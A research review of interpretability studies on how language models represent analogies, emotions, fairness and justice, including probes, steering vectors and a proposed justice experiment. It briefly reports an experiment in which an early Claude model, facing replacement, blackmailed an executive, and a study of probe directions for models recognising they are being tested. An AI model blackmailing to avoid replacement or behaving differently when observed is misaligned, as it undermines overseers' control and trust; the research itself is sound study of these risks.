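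*ARN* reported in 2023 that even GPT-4 scored below chance on far analogies when it was given no examples. Khojasteh and colleagues found the same difficulty in small models in 2026. When reasoning step by step, Qwen3 8B got 79% of near analogies right and Llama 3.1 8B got 75%, but they got only 42% and 41% of far analogies right, where guessing would give 50%. Scores below chance suggest that surface resemblance drew the models to the wrong story.

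Khojasteh and colleagues tried to correct this by having the models describe each event more abstractly before a separate program matched the stories. "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload", with the labels "struggle" and "main event". The labels also recorded whether an event was good or bad for the main character, much like Lehnert's + and −. On far analogies, matching the original events gave an accuracy of 24% with Qwen and 20% with Llama. Matching the abstract descriptions raised this to at most 47% and 46%. This removed most of the bias toward stories that were similar only on the surface, but accuracy was still no better than guessing.

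Newer and much larger models do far better. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, gave models one of the proverb stories and 20 candidates, and asked them to score how closely each candidate paralleled it. The main measure was mean average precision, which is 1 if all the stories with the same proverb come out on top. If there are two such stories and a model ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is:

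(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached about 0.82, while Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters reached only 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored a story with the same proverb higher than one without it about 89% of the time. The Llama models did so less than half the time.

The result is good evidence that current models can recognise a shared message in different stories, but the candidates included both near and far analogies, and McGovern and colleagues don't report separate scores for them. The proverb also sometimes appears in a story. In one of their example pairs, a businessperson recalls early struggles and says that the most precious gold goes through the hottest furnace. The matching story, about a young presenter who grows stronger through repeated setbacks, doesn't mention gold.

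McGovern and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Llama models to see whether the activations contained information that the models didn't use in their answers. The probes also scored about 0.35. Prompted models with that score were no better than chance at comparing two stories, so the probes probably found little. The researchers had only the answers of the models that succeeded, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those models' activations.

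### Emotions that the stories never name

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked inside the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for concepts such as guilt, fear and calm. This is the most detailed study so far of concepts extracted from stories that don't name them.

They used 171 words for emotions and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The model wrote 12 short stories for each combination of emotion and topic, or 205,200 in total. They told it not to use the emotion word or any direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what characters did, said and thought. This is stricter than Benzon's rule, which banned *justice* but let ChatGPT write *fairness*.

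The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged these over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions:

guilt vector = average for guilt stories − average for all emotions

Suppose there were only two emotions, and activations were two numbers long. If guilt stories average (5, 3) and anger stories (5, 1), the overall average is (5, 2). Subtracting it from each gives a guilt vector of (0, 1) and an anger vector of (0, −1). The 5 disappears because it is the same for both. In the same way, the subtraction removes whatever the stories for different emotions have in common, including their topics and the fact that they are stories. As a further precaution, the researchers took a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions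 in which activations varied most, and removed these from the vectors.

The resulting vectors pointed to the missing words. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated which output tokens the guilt vector directly makes more likely, and the top ones included *guilt*, *guilty*, *conscience* and *shame*. So the model has a direction that links stories about guilt to the word, even though the word never appeared in them. This is one of the connections that Hays thought a machine would need.

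To test the vectors on new text, the researchers wrote the model 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog of 14 years has died and they don't know what to do with his things. In another, the user forgot their mother's birthday, and she found out they had been at a party. The activations just before the model's reply generally matched the vector for the intended emotion. But they also matched the vector for *loving* in every case, probably because the model was about to give a sympathetic answer. The vectors therefore don't simply measure what the user feels.

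Words like "died" might have been enough to identify some of these emotions, but a test with a painkiller made that explanation much less likely. In the test, a user tells the model how many milligrams of Tylenol they have taken for back pain, and only the number changes. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that as the dose rises to dangerous levels, the *afraid* vector becomes more active and the *calm* vector less active. A number like 8,000 is alarming here only because it is the number of milligrams of Tylenol that someone has swallowed.

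In a related test, a user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams says they feel great, the pain is gone and they want help getting more. The *terrified* vector showed no clear difference between the two doses in early layers. It was more active for the larger dose only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. The user isn't terrified in either version, so the vector seems to reflect how dangerous the situation is and how the model should reply.

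The model can also represent which person feels which emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a text mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A list of the emotions in the text couldn't produce this pattern, because it wouldn't record who felt which.

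The researchers listed 64 activities and had the model choose between them in pairs. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the *blissful* vector was more active as the model read about them, and lower when the *hostile* vector was more active. Steering provided evidence that the model uses these vectors.

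They then added emotion vectors to the activations for half of the activities. Adding *blissful* raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding *hostile* lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over a given alternative half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with *blissful* and 15% with *hostile*. Across the 35 emotions tested, vectors that had predicted preferences better also tended to change them more when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

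This doesn't show that the model uses separate concepts of bliss and hostility, since a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant could produce much the same correlation. An experiment on blackmail gives more specific evidence. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Anthropic reports that adding the *desperate* vector made blackmail more common, and so did reducing the *nervous* vector. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, but here they had opposite effects, as they might in a person.

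Researchers could try the same method on justice, but justice is more complex than an emotion. One character can be guilty or afraid at one moment in a story, and the vectors track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text. Justice depends on what several people did and are owed, sometimes over the whole plot. Averaging the activations for stories about cheats, broken promises and unfair shares might also combine several patterns into one.

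The study doesn't compare stories with definitions either. Sofroniew and colleagues got similar results when they extracted vectors from dialogues, but dialogues also show people having emotions. Nobody feels guilty in the sentence "Guilt is the feeling of having done something wrong", so the guilt vector might be inactive even if the model can identify the emotion being defined. And because the researchers compared stories only with other stories, the subtraction wouldn't remove anything specific to how stories portray guilt, such as lowered eyes and unanswered letters. To find out how much of the vector represents the concept and how much reflects storytelling, they would need to extract a second set of vectors from definitions and compare the two sets.

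## Do definitions, stories and other formats share one internal pattern?

Benzon guessed that stories about justice and a definition of it might be at right angles to each other. To test this in a model, researchers could collect stories that end justly and similar ones that end unjustly. Subtracting the average activation for the unjust stories from the average for the just ones would give a story direction. Definitions of justice and injustice would give a definition direction in the same way. Each subtraction compares texts in one format, so it removes whatever all stories, or all definitions, have in common.

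Suppose each activation is a list of three numbers. The first number tracks justice in any format, the second only in stories, and the third only in definitions. Benzon's question then has three possible answers.

| Answer | Story direction | Definition direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Unrelated directions | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
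| A shared part plus parts specific to each format | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

We can describe any two directions with a cosine between 0 and 1 as a shared part plus two separate parts, so with only two formats, the last answer may just be another way to describe the angle between the directions. We learn something about the model from it only if the shared part also works in a third format or changes what the model writes.

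No study appears to have compared definitions with stories of an abstract concept in this way, but several have compared other formats.

### The same task in different formats

A prompt can describe a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or show it with examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago". This difference is similar to the one between a definition and a story. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues compared instructions and examples in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They used function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector is the sum of what a few attention heads contribute when a model performs a task. Adding it to the activations for another prompt can make the model perform the task there.

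To choose the heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so they no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact examples and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. Davidson and colleagues did the same for instructions, with unrelated text instead of shuffled examples. The 20 heads with the largest effects for examples and the 20 for instructions had seven in common in the Llama models with three billion parameters, but only four in those with eight billion. The larger models have 1,024 heads, so chance would usually produce no overlap. Adding both function vectors usually worked better than adding one, though in some models adding the same one twice helped about as much. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt rely on partly overlapping mechanisms.

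Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relational concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. Every prompt gave a few examples of the concept and then a new word. They ran 1,050 prompts through four models, two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

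They chose attention heads in two ways. For function vectors, they took the heads with the largest causal effects, as Davidson and colleagues did, measuring those effects on prompts that hid the task by pairing unrelated words, such as *house* with *cold* and *eagle* with *small*. For what they call concept vectors, they used representational similarity analysis. They measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, and chose the heads whose outputs were most alike for prompts about the same concept, regardless of format. In both cases, they added up the chosen heads' outputs to get the vector.

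Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped mostly by concept, although they kept some trace of the format. In all four models, the top five attention heads for function vectors did not overlap with the top five for concept vectors. The concept vectors were stable across formats partly because the researchers selected heads for that stability. Steering is a more independent test because it uses new prompts.

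The steering test used prompts that mixed two tasks, such as three pairs of antonyms followed by two translations from English into French. For one prompt ending in the word *salty*, Llama 3.1 70B gave the first part of the French *salé* a probability of 49% and the antonym *sweet* 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector to the activations. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

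| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | *sweet*, +56 | *sweet*, +49 |
| Open-ended, French | the first parts of two French words, apparently *sucré* and *doux*, +31 and +27 | *sweet*, +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | *sweet*, +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model start a multiple-choice answer, whereas the concept vector made *sweet* a more likely answer whichever format it came from. Across all the concepts, function vectors generally had stronger effects when the formats matched. Concept vectors had weaker but more consistent effects, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. So the heads that represent a concept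 most consistently may contribute little to the model's answers.

The near-orthogonality supports Benzon's guess less than it seems to, because these vectors are plain sums and nobody has subtracted the format from them. For example, the vectors for antonyms and synonyms might be (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1) in open-ended questions, and (0, 5, 1) and (0, 5, −1) in multiple-choice ones. The two antonym vectors then have a cosine of only 0.04, while antonyms and synonyms in the same format have a cosine of 0.92, close to the average of 0.90 for function vectors from the same type of question in Llama 3.1 70B. But if we subtract each format's average, both antonym vectors become (0, 0, 1). So vectors from two formats can be nearly orthogonal and still contain the same direction for the concept.

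*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, found stable concept vectors for antonyms and categories but none for *previous* and *next*. Prompts about those two concepts grouped instead by familiar lists, such as the days of the week, or by whether the items were words or letters. The study also found that a model could form the right concept vector and still give a wrong answer.

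These concepts are all relations between two words or items, and none of the formats is a definition or a story. Justice involves several people and acts, so its pattern could depend on the format either more or less than the pattern for *antonym* does.

### The same concept in different words

Even rewording prompts within one format can change a direction considerably. Safety researchers worry that a model might behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. To find a direction for this awareness, they subtract the average activation on prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six announcements of a test and six suggestions of ordinary use, then paired each announcement with each suggestion around the same task texts. This gave 36 directions in each of ten small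 models.

The cosine between two directions was 0.9995 when they used the same wording but different task texts, and 0.3749 when they used different wordings. A cosine of 0.3749 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees, and means that about 14% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

The 14% understates how much the directions have in common. In the earlier example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5, so only 25% of the squared length of one lies along the other, even though the shared first number accounts for half the squared length of each. Noël estimates that 27.3% of the variation in the directions was common to all wordings, 39.9% was specific to the announcement of the test and 31.5% was specific to the description of ordinary use. If so, the cosine should be about 0.27 for two directions with neither wording in common and about 0.6 or 0.7 for two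 that share one wording. Averaging over all pairs gives 0.375, almost exactly what Noël measured. This is consistent with each direction having a shared part plus parts specific to its wordings.

The choice of wording could also reverse a conclusion. In the Qwen 2.5 models, awareness of testing seemed to increase with model size under 21 of the 36 combinations and to decrease under the other 15.

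Wording is especially important in this method because it is the only difference between the prompts being compared. The task texts are the same on both sides and cancel out, which is why the cosine within one wording was so close to 1. When Noël analysed another group's prompts, in which the items varied, directions from two halves of the items had a cosine of 0.931. The story and definition directions for justice would each compare prompts in the same format. But if two announcements of a test can produce directions 68 degrees apart, a similar angle between a story direction and a definition direction might be unrelated to the difference in format.

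### How much a low cosine means

Two directions with a low cosine can still have some of the same effects. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of three kinds of question: general science, biology, and questions that invite popular misconceptions. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. Across five models, the cosines between these directions were no higher than about 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They conclude that models have separate notions of correctness.

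In the smaller of their two Qwen models, however, the science direction also worked well for choosing answers to biology questions, even though all three directions were nearly orthogonal. It was 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the model's most probable answer. It gained only 5 points on the misconception questions, compared with about 42 for the direction fitted to them, and it lowered accuracy by 11 points on a test of everyday common sense.

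The method also failed when the format changed. Using the science direction to choose among several free-form answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's first choice. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the change from short, tidy answers to rambling ones.

Low cosines can also come from having too few examples. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from two separate sets of stories about the same concept. With eight stories on each side of the contrast, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, though both were already fairly good at classifying new stories. The cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories on each side, and to above 0.99 with 500.

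*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found both general directions for truth and more specific ones. The researchers first looked for directions that separated true from false statements in every domain they tested, including definitional, empirical and fictional statements. They removed these and looked for directions that worked in only some domains, then for directions that worked in just one. The general directions were accurate in every domain, and the later searches still found more specific ones. However, the researchers chose how many directions to extract at each stage, so the number of each kind doesn't measure how much of a model's representation of truth is general.

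### Many genres, but no definitions

Scherbakov and colleagues come closest to making the comparison needed to answer Benzon's question. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and had two language models write about two million short texts. Each text had a counterpart that kept the same characters and situation but illustrated the opposite concept. The texts came in five languages and ten genres, including fables, diaries, letters, news reports and speeches. For the typical pair of concepts, no text contained the concept's name.

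The researchers left out one genre at a time and found directions from the other nine. In the three models they tested, these directions classified texts in the missing genre almost perfectly. The cosine between these directions and those found from the missing genre alone was about 0.92. Changing which model wrote the texts made more difference, lowering the cosine to about 0.87. So a concept's direction seems to vary only slightly from a fable to a news report when both sides of the contrast have the same format.

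The directions might depend on particular words, since a program that only counted words could also tell most of the paired texts apart. To check, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of ten concept pairs with bland ones such as *thing* and *place*. The new direction had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the old one for eight of the pairs, and 0.91 and 0.78 for the other two.

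Two of the study's 148 groups of concepts are about justice. They cover philosophies of punishment and the choice between rehabilitation and retribution, but not the contrast between just and unjust outcomes. The study's ten genres don't include definitions.

Definitions contain some information about cases. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts, such as plants and games, and to choose which of two examples better fitted their understanding. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, processed each definition without the concept's name. The example whose vector was closer to that of a person's definition matched their choice 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another person's definition predicted the choice nearly as well, at 60.6%. A chatbot's activations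 for justice might behave differently, because plants and games are much easier to picture and sentence encoders are specially trained to place similar sentences close together.

### An experiment for justice

The experiment needs matched texts for justice and injustice. Some should be the kind of definition Hays had in mind, a very short story with blanks, because that format is halfway between a dictionary definition and a full story. The table gives a small example.

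| Format | Justice | Injustice |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definition | Giving people what they are owed | Denying people what they are owed |
| Hays's kind of definition | Someone takes another person's property, and a judge makes them return it | Someone takes another person's property, and a judge lets them keep it |
| Story | A merchant uses false scales, and the magistrate makes him repay his customers | A merchant uses false scales, and the magistrate sends his customers away |

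A language model could write the stories without the word *justice* or its synonyms, as in Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotions, which used 1,200 stories for each emotion. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) describes a similar procedure with 125 stories for each. The stories should also avoid the main words of the definitions, such as *owed*, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising shared vocabulary. They should include cheating, broken promises and unfair sharing. Researchers should analyse these kinds of story separately as well as together, since they may not share one pattern.

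Researchers should compare stories only with stories and definitions only with definitions. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, found attention heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in three models whose activity tracks how story-like a text is. Subtracting definitions from stories would mostly detect these components. Researchers who work with stories often ignore the first 50 tokens, but many definitions are shorter than that, so an experiment with definitions would need to average over all tokens or put neutral text before each definition.

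The same formats should also cover neighbouring concepts such as mercy and revenge, each with its own opposite. A judge who lets a thief keep what he stole may be unjust, merciful or both, so the stories need to make the reasons clear. These controls are essential because different concepts can have very similar directions. In one of Scherbakov and colleagues' models, the direction from coldness to warmth had a cosine of 0.943 with the direction from indifference to empathy, which is higher than the typical cosine between two genres for the same concept. The strongest pattern across all their directions was a general difference between good and bad, which justice, mercy and most other virtues would share. The story direction for justice should therefore match the definition direction for justice better than the one for mercy.

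Split-half reliability would set the ceiling for the match. Researchers would divide the stories into two halves, find a direction from each, and measure the cosine between them, then do the same with the definitions. If the errors in the directions are independent, this formula corrects for them:

corrected cosine = cosine between formats / √(story reliability × definition reliability)

Suppose the stories have a reliability of 0.9 and the definitions only 0.4, perhaps because there are only so many ways to define justice. Correcting for reliability raises a cosine of 0.45 between the formats to 0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.75. The two halves used to estimate each reliability should have different wordings and different writers, because Noël's results show that shared wording can make reliability look far too high.

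Researchers would then train a probe on the stories and test it on the definitions, and the other way round. They should check whether it ranks the just texts above the unjust ones, since its threshold may not carry over between formats. They should also compare it with a classifier that uses only the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this control to probes for true statements. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations, while the wording-only classifier got 49% right, so shared wording doesn't explain how those probes transferred.

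For the steering test, researchers would stop the market story just before the magistrate rules and add the definition direction to the model's activations. If the model uses the same direction in both formats, adding it should make the model more likely to have the merchant repay his customers. The mercy direction, or a random direction of the same size, shouldn't have this effect. Researchers could also add the story direction while the model writes or chooses a definition.

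A corrected cosine close to 1, and well above the cosines with mercy and revenge, would mean that definitions and stories share one direction for justice. Successful steering both ways would show that the model uses that direction. If the definition of justice matched stories about mercy equally well, the shared direction would probably represent general approval rather than justice.

A corrected cosine near 0, with probes that transfer no better than the wording-only classifier, would support Benzon's guess. Even then, the two formats might arrange concepts in the same way, with justice near fairness and far from theft in both. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several dozen concepts and use representational similarity analysis.

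An intermediate result would suggest that the formats share part of a pattern. Researchers could isolate that part and test it on a format they hadn't used, such as dialogue. Hays's kind of definition would be especially informative, because if it matched the stories closely and the dictionary definition didn't, the model would be treating it as a small story and handling dictionary definitions in some other way.

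The layer at which the match appears also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues' guilt direction made the model more likely to write *guilt*. Stories and definitions of justice might likewise produce matching patterns only in the last layers, when the model is about to write *justice*. A match found only there wouldn't be evidence that the patterns share anything beyond leading the model to write the same word.

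## What has been found inside models for fairness and other moral concepts?

Researchers don't seem to have run this experiment on justice, but several have looked inside models for fairness. Most of them take their categories and test sentences from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed in the early 2000s. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts Haidt's view that people judge right and wrong by intuition, not by applying grand theories such as utilitarianism. Moral Foundations Theory sorts these intuitions into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty.

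The theory also predicts that the foundations form two groups. Care and fairness are *individualizing* because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are *binding* because they hold groups together. Surveys of people often show this pattern. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses for comparison a Norwegian survey of 1,282 people, in which scores for care and fairness correlated at 0.61 and scores for the binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between individualizing and binding foundations were only 0.08 to 0.37.

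Fairness in this sense is closely related to justice but is not the same concept. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the foundation as rewarding fairness, punishing cheating and upholding cooperation out of a sense of justice. Rodrigo's false scales clearly fall under this foundation, but Alden's choice to mend the farmer's plough has at least as much to do with care. A foundation is also a concern that people have to different degrees, whereas justice is something that an outcome has or lacks.

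The fairness foundation covers two standards that can conflict. A newer questionnaire splits it into equality and proportionality. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) quotes definitions of equality as intuitions about equal treatment and outcomes, and of proportionality as intuitions about rewards that match merit or contribution. One statement reprinted in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money. Another is that hard-working people should end up with more. Many people would accept one statement and reject the other, and would give fairness as their reason.

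### A fairness direction in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations in seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and a version with post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

The researchers started with a published set of one-sentence scenes in which someone behaves badly. In one care scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more scenes in the same style, and experts checked them. This gave a little over 200 scenes for each foundation. In another 216 scenes, someone breaks only a social convention. To get the fairness direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation at the end of the social-convention scenes from the average at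 the end of the fairness scenes.

People behave badly in both sets, so this direction points from bad manners to cheating, not from unjust outcomes to just ones. A high score along it should mean that a text concerns fairness, whether or not anyone in it is treated fairly.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by moral foundation. They measured how far each post's activation lay along a foundation's direction, then compared posts about that foundation with non-moral posts. All five directions separated the two groups to some extent in all seven base models, so training on next-token prediction alone seems enough to produce them.

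The separation was modest, however. One measure was the chance that a random post about a foundation scores higher than a random baseline post, where 50% would mean that the direction is useless. Across the five foundations, the median for the base models ranged from 56% for loyalty to 61% for authority, so fairness fell within that range. These figures are slightly too high because they come from the layer where each direction worked best on the same posts. In some layers of three of the four Llama models, posts about fairness scored lower than the baseline on the fairness direction.

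Post-training changed the directions differently in different models. It made care easier to detect in the smaller Llama model and sanctity easier to detect in Mistral, but it made all five foundations harder to detect in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the Llama models it also made the directions more consistent. The share of layers in which a direction pointed the wrong way, averaged over the foundations, fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger one. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires existing moral structure rather than creating it.

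They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features closest to each direction in four models, and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated them. Human experts checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them. Many of the features clearly concern care or authority, such as those for descriptions of extreme suffering or mentions of national leaders. Only four of the features the study lists are labeled "fairness". These concern the quality of scientific evidence, laws and institutional decisions, the duties of businesses, and the idea that selfishness comes back to hurt you. None is plainly about cheating or fair shares. The study didn't find a feature for fairness in general, though the models may have one.

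### Steering towards fairness

Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models rated how well moral statements described them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The added vector was at most a fifth as long as a typical activation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. Neither exception involved fairness, so this held for fairness in all 14 models. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, vectors of equal length moved the fairness score about 80% as far as the care score and almost five times as far as the authority score.

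This is better evidence than the Reddit test that the directions affect what a model does, but the fairness score is ambiguous because the researchers averaged the questionnaire's separate measures of equality and proportionality. A model that moved towards equal pay for everyone could therefore get the same score as one that moved towards higher pay for hard work. If the two measures moved by the same amount in opposite directions, the score wouldn't change.

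The main results also give only the effect of each direction on its own foundation, so a direction that made a model agree more with any statement would also raise the fairness score. A further experiment makes a general tendency to agree a less likely explanation for one direction, the one from authority to care. In 76% of the combinations of model and value, adding this direction strengthened values such as benevolence or weakened values such as tradition, as the theory predicts, even after the researchers corrected for that tendency. They didn't report the same check for fairness.

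### How the foundations are arranged

Yu and colleagues measured how close the foundations are to one another by computing a direction between each pair and testing how well it separated the corresponding Reddit posts. The harder the posts were to separate, the closer the foundations. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, contrary to the theory's prediction that fairness and care belong together. Loyalty and authority were close together in every model, and sanctity was far from the rest in 12. Overall, care was roughly on one side, sanctity on another, and fairness, loyalty and authority in between.

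Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and post-training both reward compliance, which would bring these three foundations closer together. Post-training can't be the main reason, because fairness was also closer to authority than to care in six of the seven base models. Perhaps people who write about unfairness on Reddit are often complaining about someone in charge.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) covers six moral foundations, including liberty, in three OLMo base models with between one and seven billion parameters. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences from handwritten examples. One sentence in each pair was about the foundation, and the other was a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each foundation on 32 of the pairs, then used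 the probe's weights as a direction.

In the stable layers of the smallest model, the cosine similarity between the directions for two foundations averaged 0.26. If all six directions share one part equally, that part makes up about 26% of each direction's squared length. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had an average cosine of only 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model has distinct directions for the foundations, plus something that all moral content shares.

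The comparison shows less than the gap between 0.26 and 0.013 might suggest, because care and fairness are both moral concerns, while tense and sentiment belong to different fields. Six topics from any one field, such as six branches of medicine, might also share a component. Comparing several such fields would show whether 0.26 is unusual.

Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence for the two groups of foundations that the theory predicts, but the test was too weak to provide any. The test compared the predicted grouping with every other way to divide the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten ways in total, so even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the smallest model, it never ranked higher than fourth, and the lowest p-value was 0.40. These results don't rule out a small effect.

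The two studies seem to disagree about sanctity. Yu and colleagues found it isolated, while Reblitz-Richardson reports that the most consistent cluster was care with sanctity, which appeared in 10 of the smallest model's 16 layers. The published cosines suggest that this is mostly a difference in method. At layers 7 and 15, care and sanctity have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations, and loyalty and authority are the closest pair. Care is also closer to fairness than to sanctity in both layers. A clustering procedure has to put outliers somewhere, and it can put two of them together even if they have little in common. Fairness also has a similar position in both studies:

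| Foundation | Cosine with fairness, layer 7 | Cosine with fairness, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Authority | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Care | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Liberty | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Sanctity | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The differences in the table are small, and each direction comes from only 32 pairs of sentences. Still, neither study found that fairness is grouped with care, even though they used different models, texts and measures. This isn't evidence against the theory as an account of people. Yu and colleagues point out that the grouping also varies across cultures.

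### One foundation, two sets of cases

Small samples affect these directions much more than they affect the probes' accuracy. The smallest model's activations have 2,048 numbers, so many different probes can fit the 64 training sentences. Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, but the test set had only 16 sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the directions depend on the texts by recomputing them from the published scenes that Yu and colleagues had started from, with five scenes for each foundation. In the largest OLMo model, the two fairness directions had a cosine of only 0.14. Directions for different foundations were more alike when they came from the same set of texts, with average cosines of about 0.4 in one set and 0.6 in the other. Part of that similarity comes from subtracting the same neutral texts for every foundation, and five scenes is a very small sample.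 For all six foundations, the cosine between the two versions of the direction was positive, as expected if the directions reflect something real. But 0.14 is too low to treat either direction as *the* fairness direction, and wording alone can change a direction considerably.

The same problem complicates Reblitz-Richardson's results for dilemmas. Claude wrote 20 dilemmas for each pair of foundations, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. A probe learned to tell the dilemmas for each pair from neutral texts, and its weights gave a dilemma direction. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated how much of this direction the directions for the two foundations could account for. If those were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the dilemma direction was (0.3, 0.2, 0.93), the share would be:

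0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13

The real share averaged 12% at the best layer for each pair, compared with 4% for pairs of foundations that the dilemma wasn't about, so the model connects a dilemma with the right foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the other 88% represents the conflict itself, though it could also reflect the narrative style of the dilemmas. By the same measure, the two fairness directions account for only about 2% of each other (0.14²). Those directions come from a different method and a larger model, but they show that a large remainder doesn't necessarily mean the model represents something new.

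The two foundations usually contributed about equally to a dilemma direction. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents the tension and has not already resolved it. But the probe only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral texts, which involves recognising both concerns. In the blacksmith story, a model could recognise Elara's need and Garrick's claim equally well and still give an answer that favours one of them.

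### Probes for justice by name

To find out whether a model represents an outcome as just, researchers need to compare just cases with unjust ones. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, did this with ETHICS, a set of test questions with a section on justice. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) illustrates that section with two claims that have almost the same wording but opposite answers: it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner on your anniversary, but not if you have cheated on him. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, defines justice as treating similar cases similarly and divides it into impartiality and desert.

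Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan asked six models whether each scenario was just, with A and B as the possible answers, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. They trained other probes on ETHICS questions about duties, consequences, character and everyday morality. The probes worked well on the kind of question they were trained on. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best accuracy ranged from 84% for consequences to 95% for character, with justice in between. But the probe for everyday morality was right only 51% of the time on justice questions. The researchers conclude that models don't represent ethics as a single direction from bad to good.

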